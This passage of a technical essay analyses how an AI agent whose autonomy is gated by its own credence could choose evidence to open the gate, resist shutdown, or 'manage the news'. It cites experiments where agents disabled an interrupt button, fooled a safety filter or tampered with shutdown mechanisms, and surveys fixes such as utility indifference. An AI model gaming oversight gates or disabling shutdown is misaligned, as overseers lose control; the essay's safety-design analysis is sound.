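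Letting each model learn is not enough to prevent it. Suppose each model starts with a guess t for the probability of a match and a stubbornness s. After n pairs, of which k matched, it predicts another match with probability

(s × t + k) / (s + n).

A model with an s of 10 changes its prediction quickly, while one with an s of a billion hardly changes it at all. If the set contains models with every value of s, then however much evidence the agent collects, some models' predictions will have barely changed, and the predictions will still range from almost 0 to almost 1.

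Limiting stubbornness solves the problem. If s is 2 for every model and t can be anything between 0 and 1, the range of predictions has a width of 2/(n + 2) after n pairs, which is 0.1 after 18 pairs. Designers could also have the agent drop models that predict much worse than the best one, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does when its credence in a model is small enough. If the agent drops every model that assigned the evidence less than a tenth of the probability that the best model did, 20 matching pairs in a row would remove all values of c below about 0.89. But an agent that drops models too readily may discard the true one.

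Inertia matters a great deal for an agent that must defer until its models agree. If its set of probabilities is too wide to narrow, the models will not come to agree however many pairs of tosses it watches, so the prospect of acting without deferring gives it no reason to watch them. It would have to see the outcome itself or defer forever. The designers might not notice the problem at first, because each model would be updating exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

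### Risk aversion and doubt about updating

Agents with a single credence can also avoid free evidence. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory describes agents that care about the spread of possible results as well as their average. Such an agent values a bet by starting with the worst result and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the function is the square of the chance, and the agent is 90% sure of winning a bet that pays 1 or nothing. The bet is worth 0.81 to the agent, which could instead take a certain 0.5. It is also offered a free test that is right 80% of the time. A negative result would lower its chance of winning to 69% and the value of the bet to 0.48, so it would take the certain 0.5. Before the test, the plan to bet only after a positive result is worth 0.5 × 0.98² + 0.5 × 0.72² ≈ 0.74, less than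 the 0.81 from betting at once, so the agent avoids the test. It violates independence, since it prefers the bet to the certain 0.5 before the test but would reverse that preference after a negative result. According to Neth, Buchak herself regards this aversion to information as a serious drawback of the theory. In *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, Kinney and Bright (2021) use risk-weighted utility to explain why people at the top of unequal societies often know so little about inequality, although information about it is easy to find.

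Even an ordinary expected-utility maximizer may refuse free evidence if it doubts that it will update correctly. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second of two independent fair coin tosses, winning 1 if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong. She should decline, and seeing the first toss should not change her mind. But she thinks that, with probability ε, seeing it would make her commit the gambler's fallacy, so that after heads she would become confident of tails. She would then take a bet that she now values at −1/2, so the expected value of looking is −ε/2.

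The same can happen when the evidence is useful. In Neth's second example, the coin has an unknown bias, and after seeing one toss, Ann should think the next has a two-thirds chance of landing the same way. A small bet on that result would then be worth 1/3, but if she overreacts, she will take a large bet that she now values at −2. If ε is her probability of overreacting, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should refuse the free evidence when ε is more than 1/7. Her doubt alone makes looking a bad choice, even if she would update perfectly every time. If these arguments are right, paying to avoid free evidence is not always irrational, which weakens the case against sets of probabilities. But an agent that distrusts only its own updating has no reason to avoid a test if a mentor it trusts will interpret the result and make the decision.

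## Firms, regulators and managers: gathering evidence to win permission

A company that wants to sell a new drug runs the trials, but a regulator interprets the results and decides whether to allow sales. Economists have solved several models of such arrangements, in which one party gathers the evidence and another decides whether to give permission based on what it believes. The party gathering evidence often wants permission whatever the truth is, and this affects which tests it prefers.

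### Designing a test to cross a threshold

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both start with a credence of 0.3 that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if her credence reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must report the result honestly.

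Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and after a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates a defendant with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

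This is consistent with probability theory, because the judge's credence rises to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and falls to 0 with probability 0.4, so it still averages 0.3. The prosecutor never raises her credence above 0.5, because more certainty would not help him. When the result favours the defendant, the prosecutor lets her credence fall to 0, because he has lost the case anyway. No test can make conviction more likely, since 0.5 times the chance of conviction cannot exceed 0.3.

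| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 100% |

The judge gets no more verdicts right with the prosecutor's investigation than with none. An agent that wanted to act correctly would choose the perfect test if it were free, and so would the gated agent with two world models. The prosecutor prefers the weakest evidence that opens the gate. If the judge's initial credence in guilt were 0.6, the prosecutor would want no investigation, because the judge would convict every defendant without one but only 60% of them after a perfect one.

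Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the requirement to report honestly can be relaxed. The outcome is the same if the prosecutor may withhold results, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he shows her. They give drug trials as a real example, since companies must submit each trial's design to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance.

Registering a design may not be enough if the researcher knows something about the subjects that the evaluator does not. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which researchers could use private information to select their samples. The researchers used it largely as theory predicted, but the evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from the predictions.

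### Paying for research step by step

The prosecutor can choose any test for free, but the firm in Henry and Ottaviani's (2019) *Research and the Approval Process* pays for research as it goes. Each moment of research raises or lowers everyone's credence that the drug is good, and the firm decides whether to continue, apply for approval or give up. The firm gains the same amount from approval whether the drug is good or bad. The regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one.

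Research ends with approval if the credence rises to an upper threshold, the approval bar, and the firm abandons the drug if the credence falls to a lower threshold. The firm chooses the lower threshold by weighing the cost of more research against its chance of still reaching the bar. A higher bar makes approval more expensive and less likely, so the firm gives up sooner.

In an invented example, the initial credence is again 0.3. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good drug and loses 1 from approving a bad one, so it breaks even at a credence of 0.5. Neither side minds delay. The cost of research is set so that, if approval required a credence of 0.5, the firm would give up when the credence fell to 0.1.

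| Approval bar | Firm gives up at | Chance of approval | Chance that the drug is good but abandoned | Chance that the drug is bad but approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0% | 30% | 0% |

With a bar of 0.9, the firm does no research at all. The regulator has asked for so much evidence that it gets none.

The bar for approval depends on what the firm and the regulator can each commit to. Under *firm authority*, the firm may apply only once, and the regulator must then accept or reject. The regulator accepts at 0.5, so the firm stops its research at that point. As research gets cheaper, the firm continues for longer after bad results, and its chance of approval approaches the prosecutor's 60%.

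If the regulator can instead keep asking for more evidence, it will. At a credence of 0.5 it expects to gain nothing from approving, so it loses nothing by waiting while the firm pays for more research. In the example, a regulator that lost almost nothing by waiting would not approve until its credence rose above 0.9, and the firm would foresee this and never start the research.

The regulator does better if it can announce a bar in advance and keep to it. It then chooses a lower bar than it would later want, because a lower bar keeps the firm testing after bad results. In the example, the regulator's best bar is about 0.72. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this kind of commitment leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without it.

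They compare the three arrangements with the history of American drug regulation. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research. Officials gained the power to ask for more evidence as a result of a 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people. Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, let the FDA set standards before research began.

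### When the firm should have authority

Henry and Ottaviani judge each arrangement by the sum of the firm's and the regulator's payoffs, minus the cost of research. If research were free and delay harmless, commitment by the regulator would be ideal, because the regulator would demand complete certainty and the firm would provide it. Firm authority would let through too many bad drugs. They show that this ranking reverses once research is expensive enough.

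A powerful regulator then has two drawbacks. The firm abandons drugs too early under every arrangement, because it ignores what the regulator would gain from more research, and a higher bar makes it give up even sooner. The regulator also ignores the firm's research costs and its gain from approval, so it may set the bar too high even for drugs that turn out well.

In the example, a bar of 0.5 gives the regulator an expected payoff of 0 and the firm about 35% of what approval is worth to it, after research costs. A bar of 0.7 gives the regulator 0.10 and the firm about 10%. If approval is worth 0.2 to the firm, their combined payoff is 0.07 with the lower bar and 0.12 with the higher one. If approval is worth 0.5 and research costs rise in proportion, so that the firm behaves as before, the totals are 0.17 and 0.15, and firm authority gives the higher total.

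This conclusion depends on valuing a unit of the firm's profit the same as a unit of benefit to patients. Someone who cared only about patients would never choose firm authority, because under it the regulator approves only when it expects to gain nothing.

A regulator that counts research costs may want to prevent some research. Henry and Ottaviani show that for an unpromising drug, the regulator should set the approval standard so high that the firm never starts testing. A strict standard can also discourage wasteful trials when the drug's price gives the firm too strong a motive to run them.

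### Lowering the bar to keep the firm testing

Henry and Ottaviani's regulator commits to a single bar for approval. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) lets the regulator commit to any rule, including one that depends on how the research has gone. The best rule starts with a fixed bar. When the evidence gets so bad that the firm is about to quit, the regulator lowers the bar just enough to keep it going. The regulator lowers the bar again each time the evidence reaches a new low, and never raises it. If the evidence gets bad enough, the regulator lets the firm quit.

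In the example with a bar of 0.7, the firm is ready to quit when its credence falls to 0.17, which would leave the regulator with nothing. If the regulator then lowers the bar to 0.6, the firm continues until its credence reaches about 0.13. This gives the regulator some chance of approving a drug at a credence of 0.6, where it still expects to gain.

The drawback is that drugs approved after long and disappointing research are more often bad. In the example, 30% of drugs approved at a bar of 0.7 are bad, compared with 40% at a bar of 0.6. McClellan sees a similar logic in the FDA's 2018 proposal to relax the criteria for Alzheimer's drug trials, which came after many failures had discouraged investment. However, that case involved many drugs, and the model has only one.

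The best rule can be different if the firm starts with private information about its drug. The regulator may then offer a fast track, with a low initial bar for approval, to firms that claim to be optimistic. If the evidence falls to a set level, the firm leaves the fast track and the bar jumps up. A firm that privately doubts its drug thinks it is more likely to lose the fast track, so it has less reason to exaggerate. Higher research costs can even help the regulator, because a pessimistic firm is less willing to pay them, whereas without private information they always hurt the regulator.

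### Restrictions that make ignorance expensive

The firm and the regulator want different things. In *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005), by contrast, a manager and an employee agree completely about which decision is best in each situation. The manager can still gain by restricting the employee's choices, because the employee does the work of investigating and ignores its benefit to the manager.

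Szalay's example has three possible decisions: low (−2), middle (0) and high (2). Their probabilities of being the right one are 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, respectively. The manager and the employee each lose the square of the distance between the chosen decision and the right one. An employee who doesn't investigate chooses the middle, for an expected payoff of −3. One who investigates always chooses correctly and loses nothing.

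If the manager forbids the middle decision, an uninformed employee has to guess between low and high, for an expected payoff of −7. An informed employee loses only when the middle decision would have been right, for an expected payoff of −1.

| Permitted decisions | Uninformed | Informed | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, middle, high | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Low, high | −7 | −1 | 6 |

If investigating costs the employee 3.5, they will investigate only under the ban. The ban then raises the manager's payoff from −3 to −1 and lowers the employee's from −3 to −4.5. The manager gains more than the employee loses, so the manager could compensate the employee. If investigating cost 5, the employee would still investigate under the ban, but their combined payoff would be lower than without it.

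Courts sometimes require a judge to either convict or acquit. Without the option of a compromise verdict, the judge has more reason to study the evidence.

In Szalay's general model, the decision can be any number in a range, and effort raises the chance of discovering the right one. The best restriction removes a block of decisions centred on the one an uninformed employee would choose. It leaves the extremes available, because an employee who could not act on extreme findings would have less reason to look for them. A restriction is worth imposing only on employees who already care a fair amount about the decision, because those who care very little would barely respond and those who care a great deal investigate anyway. In one numerical example, the best restriction removes about 4.5% of the range when every decision is equally likely to be right, and about 17% when the right decision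 almost always lies at one end.

The manager must also be able to keep to the restriction. If the investigation fails, both the manager and the employee would then prefer to allow the middle options, and an employee who expected this would have no extra reason to investigate.

### The shape of the best restriction

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) adds a conflict of interest. The employee in their model also has to work to learn the right decision, but prefers higher decisions than the manager does, as a department head might always want a larger budget. Ball and Gao prove that the best set of permitted decisions takes one of three forms.

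If the bias is small, the best set of permitted decisions has a gap around the decision the employee would choose without information, and a cap on high decisions. The gap encourages investigation and the cap limits the effect of the bias. If the bias is large, the best set can be a range with no gap and a cap below the decision the employee would choose without information. This lower cap both encourages investigation and limits the effect of the bias.

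The third form adds one isolated high option to a capped range. Both sides think this option is too high in every situation, but an employee who learns that the situation calls for a very high decision would still rather take it than stay under the cap. This gives the employee a reason to investigate. Ball and Gao show that this form can be best when information is very expensive.

Ball and Gao also find that a manager may prefer a slightly biased employee to an unbiased one. Without evidence, an unbiased employee would favour the same decision as the manager, so forbidding that decision hurts both when an investigation fails. A slightly biased employee would favour a different decision, which the manager can forbid while still permitting their own. Only a small bias is useful. In their main example, where the right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the manager never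 wants an employee whose preferred decision is more than about 0.045 too high.

### Comparison with a gate on the agent's own beliefs

A gate can encourage investigation for the same reason as Szalay's ban, even if the agent does not want freedom for its own sake. Both can reduce an uninformed agent's payoff more than an informed agent's, and the difference adds to the value of information. The ban reduces the uninformed employee's payoff by 4 and the informed employee's by 1, so it adds 3 to the value of information.

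The effect depends on what the agent already believes. An employee who had ruled out the high decision would respond to Szalay's ban by choosing low whatever an investigation showed, so would have no reason to investigate. This fits Whitmeyer's result that an outright ban cannot make information more valuable at every belief the agent might hold.

Szalay's ban stays the same whatever the employee learns, so the employee has the same two options before and after investigating. Good's theorem therefore applies, and free evidence can never hurt them. A gate, by contrast, can shut after a bad result, which gives an agent just above the threshold a reason to avoid some tests.

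The two also differ in what happens to an agent that stays uninformed. Szalay's employee, if uninformed, has to make a poor choice, and the prospect of this motivates them to investigate. An uncertain gated agent hands the decision to a mentor, and the better it thinks the mentor is, the less it gains from investigating. Designers who provide a good mentor to make deference safe therefore weaken the agent's motive to resolve its doubts.

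The models of approval fit the earlier agent whose gate guards against a harm that its own goal doesn't include. Acting is worth 1 to that agent and deferring is worth 0.6, and it may act only if its credence that acting is harmless is at least 0.9. If that credence starts at 0.8, a perfect test raises the agent's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.92. The agent, like the prosecutor, prefers a weaker test that moves the credence to exactly 0.9 with probability 8/9, and otherwise to 0, because that test raises the payoff to about 0.96.

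The agent can benefit from choosing its own tests without deceiving itself. It knows how the test works and updates correctly, so when its credence reaches 0.9, it expects acting to be harmless nine times out of ten. But designers who set 0.9 as a minimum may have expected the agent to be much more certain than that most times it acted. If it chooses its own tests, it will tend to act at exactly 0.9. It would never act when acting was harmful if it used the perfect test, but it does so about 9% of the time with the test it prefers.

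A firm may also know things about its drug that the regulator does not, as in McClellan's fast-track model, so the belief that determines approval can differ from the firm's own. A gate on the agent's true credence avoids this problem, but designers can face it if their gate relies on the agent's reports or on evidence that the agent selects.

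## Ways to remove the incentive, and what they cost

The designers of an artificial agent can change its gate, its payoffs and the way it plans, whereas a regulator can't easily change what a firm wants. We can test such changes on the earlier example with two world models. The agent may act alone at a credence of 0.9 or more, and otherwise leaves the choice to a mentor, from whom it expects a payoff of 0.6.

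Designers could keep the mentor available after the gate opens, or keep the gate open once it has opened. They could also reward the agent for deferring, make the gate ignore evidence that the agent produces, or have the agent plan as if there were no gate. The table shows what a free test is worth to the agent under each change.

| Change | 80% test at 0.80 | 80% test at 0.92 | Perfect test at 0.80 |
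|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | −0.035 | 0.4 |
| Mentor stays available | 0.232 | −0.035 | 0.4 |
| Opened gate stays open | 0.232 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Pay for deferring | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gate ignores the agent's own evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plans without the gate | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

An agent with no gate and no mentor would value these tests at 0, 0 and 0.2, so a change that restores those figures leaves only the ordinary value of knowledge. (A perfect test at 0.92 is worth 0.08 in every row.)

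### Changing when the gate opens and shuts

Keeping the mentor available helps an agent that thinks highly of its mentor, because passing a test no longer means losing the mentor. But it doesn't help an agent at 0.92 that rates its mentor at 0.6, since a negative result still hands control to the mentor. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly proves that an optimal agent resists shutdown at any belief where carrying on is worth strictly more than shutting down.

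When the mentor is available, avoidance disappears only if the agent rates the mentor at 0.9 or above, which is the gate's threshold. A good track record might persuade the agent to rate the mentor that highly. *The Veto Variable* notes that even an agent certain of its goal has a reason to keep its overseers if it expects them to catch its mistakes. This takes more of the mentor's time, because an agent at 0.92 that rates its mentor at 0.95 will keep asking for help even after the gate allows it to act alone.

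Letting an opened gate stay open does remove the avoidance at 0.92. After a negative result the agent still acts, at a credence of 0.742, so with the test it expects

0.752 × 0.979 + 0.248 × 0.742 = 0.92,

the same as without it. The designers, however, lose the protection they built the gate for, because a bad result no longer brings back the mentor. If the mentor is really right 95% of the time, this lowers the expected payoff by 0.248 × (0.95 − 0.742), or about 0.05 per decision.

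The agent below the threshold also still has an incentive to open the gate, and it now gains more by doing so. Suppose an agent with credence 0.8 sees the results of two tests, each 80% accurate, before it has to decide. Under the original gate, it may act only if both results are positive, which has a probability of 52%. If the gate stays open once opened, a positive first result is enough. The agent then acts 68% of the time, including when a negative second result returns its credence to 0.8.

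A compromise would let the gate shut again only when the agent's credence in the likelier model falls below 0.6. Below that level the agent would rather defer to the mentor anyway, so it has no reason to avoid the test. But whether the agent defers then depends on its opinion of the mentor, and a gate is most useful when that opinion is wrong.

### Paying the agent to defer

Designers can leave the gate alone and compensate the agent instead. Whenever it defers, it receives the mentor's payoff plus the difference between what it would expect from acting freely and what it expects from the mentor:

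top-up = max(p, 1 − p) − 0.6.

At a credence of 0.8, the top-up is 0.2. If the agent starts at 0.92 and gets a negative result, the top-up is 0.142. Each amount equals what the agent would otherwise lose by handing over. At every credence, the agent then has the same expected value as it would without the gate, so the 80% test is worth nothing from either starting credence. A perfect test is still worth 0.2 at 0.8 because it shows which action is right.

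If the mentor is better than the agent, the top-up becomes a penalty. With a mentor worth 0.95 and an agent worth 0.8, it would subtract 0.15 when the agent defers. The agent would have no incentive to avoid the mentor, but it would also have no incentive to seek out a good one.

This idea goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI would have a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposes linking the explosives to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement. In the worlds where the event happens, the designers adjust the AI's utility by subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds where it does not happen. The AI then has no preference about whether the event happens, and the designers do not need to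 understand the rest of its goal.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied the method to a shutdown button. Their agent acts, its programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. A fixed reward for shutting down does not work, because the agent will make sacrifices to prevent a press if the reward is too low and to cause one if it is too high.

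A fixed top-up fails in the gate example too. A top-up of 0.2 is correct at a credence of 0.8, but it would also leave the agent with 0.8 after a negative result had lowered its credence to 0.5. Because the top-up is too large after a negative result, the 80% test would be worth 0.096 to the agent at a credence of 0.8.

Soares and colleagues therefore tie the payment to the agent's first action:

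payoff after a press = shutdown payoff + expected normal payoff if nobody presses − expected shutdown payoff if somebody does.

They prove that an agent with this payoff would not give up any of its normal payoff to change the chance of a press. They also find two serious faults.

One problem is that the agent can profit by "managing the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal payoff without a press is 10. The agent receives the same amount after a press, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm.

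A badly calculated top-up would have the same effect on the gated agent. Suppose that whenever the agent at 0.92 deferred, it received what it expects when the gate stays open. With the 80% test, the gate stays open only after a positive result, when the agent expects 0.979. The agent would then get 0.979 whatever the result, so it would seek the test to gain an extra 0.059. To prevent this, the designers have to calculate the top-up from the agent's credence after the result, as in the formula above.

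The other fault is that an indifferent agent has no reason to preserve the button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, but it would not accept the slightest inconvenience to do so. The compensated agent in the gate example would also let its link to the mentor fail if that saved it 0.001. Soares and colleagues think this fault is harder to fix, because the compensation offsets the agent's loss from whatever it destroys. Thorstad does not count preserving safety measures as part of the shutdown problem, but designers cannot ignore it if their agent writes other programs.

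Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, note that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting its compensation, so it has no incentive to preserve it. They suggest making the compensation very slightly too large, so that the agent would lose expected reward by deleting it.

The balance also has to be almost exact. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a version in which the agent is compensated only after it reaches a situation where the button works. The agent will then avoid such situations for a trivial gain, such as being able to reuse the button's hardware. If designers keep the agent perfectly indifferent, its preferences no longer determine what it does. They could tell it to break ties by deferring, but it would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and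 they would have little reason to give it any autonomy.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) calls the balancing nearly impossible and proposes giving the AI duties instead. The AI would prefer to keep running but would have a duty not to interfere with the shutdown button and a duty to shut down when it is pressed. This removes the need to calculate an exact balance, though the paper concedes that the AI would have a motive to look for loopholes in its duties.

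### Evidence the agent cannot steer

An agent that conditionalizes cannot expect to push its credence in a chosen direction, but it can change the chance that the gate opens by choosing which tests to run. For the agent with a credence of 0.8, that chance is zero without a test, 68% with the test that is 80% accurate, and 100% with a perfect test. Designers might therefore restrict which evidence counts toward opening the gate.

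Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, draw the necessary distinction between riggable and uninfluenceable ways for an agent to learn what reward to pursue. In their example, a child will adopt whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Being a banker brings a reward of 10, and being a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is *riggable*. If the parents are certain to agree but the child does not know on which career, asking either parent only reveals a fact that the child did not influence, so the process is *uninfluenceable*.

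A riggable learning process can make an agent avoid questions. In one simulation, a robot knows that both parents would say "doctor", but its learning rule gives each career equal weight until it asks. The robot goes directly for the banker's money without asking, because it expects a payoff of 4.9 by its current estimate. By the standard it would have adopted after asking, the payoff is −0.1. A robot that updated on what it already knew would not have this reason to avoid asking.

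Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent cannot change its average result, but this weaker property is not enough. They describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards without changing which side it will play. Each reward still has a probability of one half, but the program now only has to lose its game, which is much easier than winning. A gate on a credence has a similar weakness, since the agent can choose how widely its tests spread the posteriors.

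Another option is to make the gate respond only to tests that other people schedule. If the agent runs the 80% test itself, a positive result at 0.8 does not open the gate and a negative result at 0.92 does not shut it, so the test is worth nothing to the agent in either case. But at 0.8 the agent now has no use for a perfect test either, because it would learn the right action and still have to defer to a mentor who is wrong 40% of the time, unless it could pass on what it had learned. At 0.92, the designers would be ignoring a genuine warning when the result is negative. They could count only the agent's unfavourable results, but then it would again have a reason to avoid them.

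Another approach uses what the evidence would have been if the agent had not interfered. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to pursue the reward that someone wrote an hour ago cannot influence that reward. An agent told to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the reward itself. An agent told to pursue what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on again cannot influence the reward, because a message it writes itself is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained in that case.

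Armstrong and O'Rourke give a more practical example. At a concert, a robot hands out wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the guests are adults, and appearances are right two times in three. Human staff check 1% of the guests and penalize mistakes. If the robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, it earns about 0.50 per guest by judging age as well as it can from appearances, and 0.99 by giving everyone a wristband. The solution is to base the reward for drinks on whether the guest *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

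The wristband solution works because the robot's reward is proportional to the probability that the guest would have a wristband. A gate that opened when such a probability reached 0.9 would bring back the original problem, because the agent could again choose tests for their chance of reaching 0.9. A gate with a threshold needs an actual schedule of tests that the agent cannot alter.

Designers also have to fix such a schedule early. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to settle in advance exactly what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a related risk, that agents whose goals people can amend have a reason to manipulate those people into removing obstacles. A gated agent could put similar pressure on whoever schedules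 its tests.

### Planning as if there were no gate

The agent can also leave the gate out of its plans, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does, so that it has no incentive to open the gate or keep it open.

Making an agent treat an event as impossible is closely related to compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent that cannot affect the probability of an event behaves the same whether it treats the event as impossible or gets a fixed reward whenever it happens. For example, someone who is sure that a coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will someone whose payoff is fixed if the coin lands heads, because losing the bet would not change their payoff.

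When an agent can affect an event, it matters how the agent assumes the event won't happen. The agent that built an arm to press its own button also acted as if nobody would press it, but it did so by *conditioning* on the button staying unpressed. This let it treat a press after bad news as a way of preventing the news. A gated agent avoids this mistake if it plans as though it would stay in control whatever the tests showed.

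The main drawback is that an agent that never expects the mentor to take over does not prepare for it. For example, an agent controlling a chemical plant might begin a procedure that the plant's operator could not safely finish. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse an alternative from 2016 called causal indifference. A causally indifferent agent plans both for receiving a shutdown instruction and for not receiving one, but ignores its own influence on which happens. It therefore has a reason to stay able to shut down and to avoid building other agents that would disobey. It still has no reason to keep the human properly informed, so a mentor could take over without hearing about the result that shut the gate.

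An agent may also learn about its gate during training, depending partly on the learning algorithm. Q-learning ignores overrides of the agent's actions, while direct search for high total reward adapts to them. Langlois and Everitt show that a third method, Sarsa, can do either, because it scores an action partly by the action that comes next. If the designers use the agent's own choice as that next action, Sarsa ignores the overrides. If they use the action that was actually carried out, the agent can learn to avoid situations where overrides lower its reward. They also mention an experiment in which an agent learned to fool the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

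*Enter the Matrix* (2017) shows that an agent interrupted during training can learn to prevent the interruptions. A simulated agent earned reward by staying on a blue square, and a red button could interrupt it. The agent learned by trial and error to walk to the button, disable it and return, which gave it a total reward of 9,945, only slightly below the maximum. The paper proposes keeping the agent in a simulated version of its world after someone presses the button, so that it perceives no loss. That would be awkward for an agent that also has to gather evidence, because it would update its credences on false results from the simulation.

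These experiments used small artificial worlds, and none of the gates depended on what the learner believed. Still, the results suggest that designers have to build ignorance of the gate into the objective, because ordinary reward can teach an agent to work around it. Modern language models usually learn from rewards for whole attempts at a task, which resembles direct search more than Q-learning. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing responses to shutdown requests, cites evidence that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This behavior could come partly from what they learned outside any gated training, such as from text about AI systems and off switches.

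### Testing a design with a diagram

Designers can check for some of these incentives before they build an agent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams*, which show an agent's decision, its payoff and other relevant quantities, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a quantity to the decision means that the agent knows that quantity when it decides.

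A diagram allows an incentive to *observe* a quantity that the decision does not affect if, with an arrow added from that quantity to the decision, the quantity could still add to what the agent already knows about the payoff. It allows an incentive to *control* a quantity if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that quantity, to the payoff. Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the arrows alone can do better than these two. If a diagram fails a test, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive, and if it passes, at least one choice can.

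In one example, a system recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. A path runs from posts to the user's opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. The designers can remove the path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences.

The gated agent makes two decisions, whether to test and then how to act. The control test covers a single decision, so treat the test as that decision and fix the rule for acting later. Two paths then lead from the test to the payoff:

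test → result → credence → agent's action → payoff

test → result → credence → gate → who acts → payoff

The first provides the ordinary value of knowledge, which designers will usually want to keep. The second may give the agent an incentive to control the gate. To remove that incentive, designers have to break the connection between the test and the gate, or between the gate and the payoff.

If the gate ignores the agent's own evidence, no path leads from the agent's test to the gate. If the gate stays open once opened, the arrow from credence to gate disappears when the gate opens. Keeping the mentor available removes no arrows, which is consistent with this approach failing when the agent thinks poorly of the mentor.

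Compensation is harder to show in a diagram, because the gate still affects who acts and the top-up cancels only the effect on the payoff. For both kinds of indifference, Carey and Everitt draw the problem that the agent in effect solves. Their diagram has no arrow from the agent's first decision to the human's instruction, although the decision may affect the instruction in the real world. Planning without a gate needs to be drawn the same way.

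The observation test can show whether the useful incentive remains. It treats the action as the decision and checks whether the agent could benefit from knowing which model is true. The agent could benefit as long as it chooses the action, because the true model directly affects the payoff. But if the gate is shut and does not depend on the agent's evidence, the mentor chooses the action and the agent cannot use what it learns.

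The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible, but not its strength or direction. The same diagram describes the agent at 0.8, which seeks the 80% test, and the agent at 0.92, which avoids it. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, which happens here whenever a gate opens or shuts.

A diagram is also useful only to the extent that it matches what the agent is optimizing. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. Designers can read that problem from the code if the agent plans explicitly, but for a trained network they have to infer it from behaviour, for example by offering the same test just above and just below the threshold and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.
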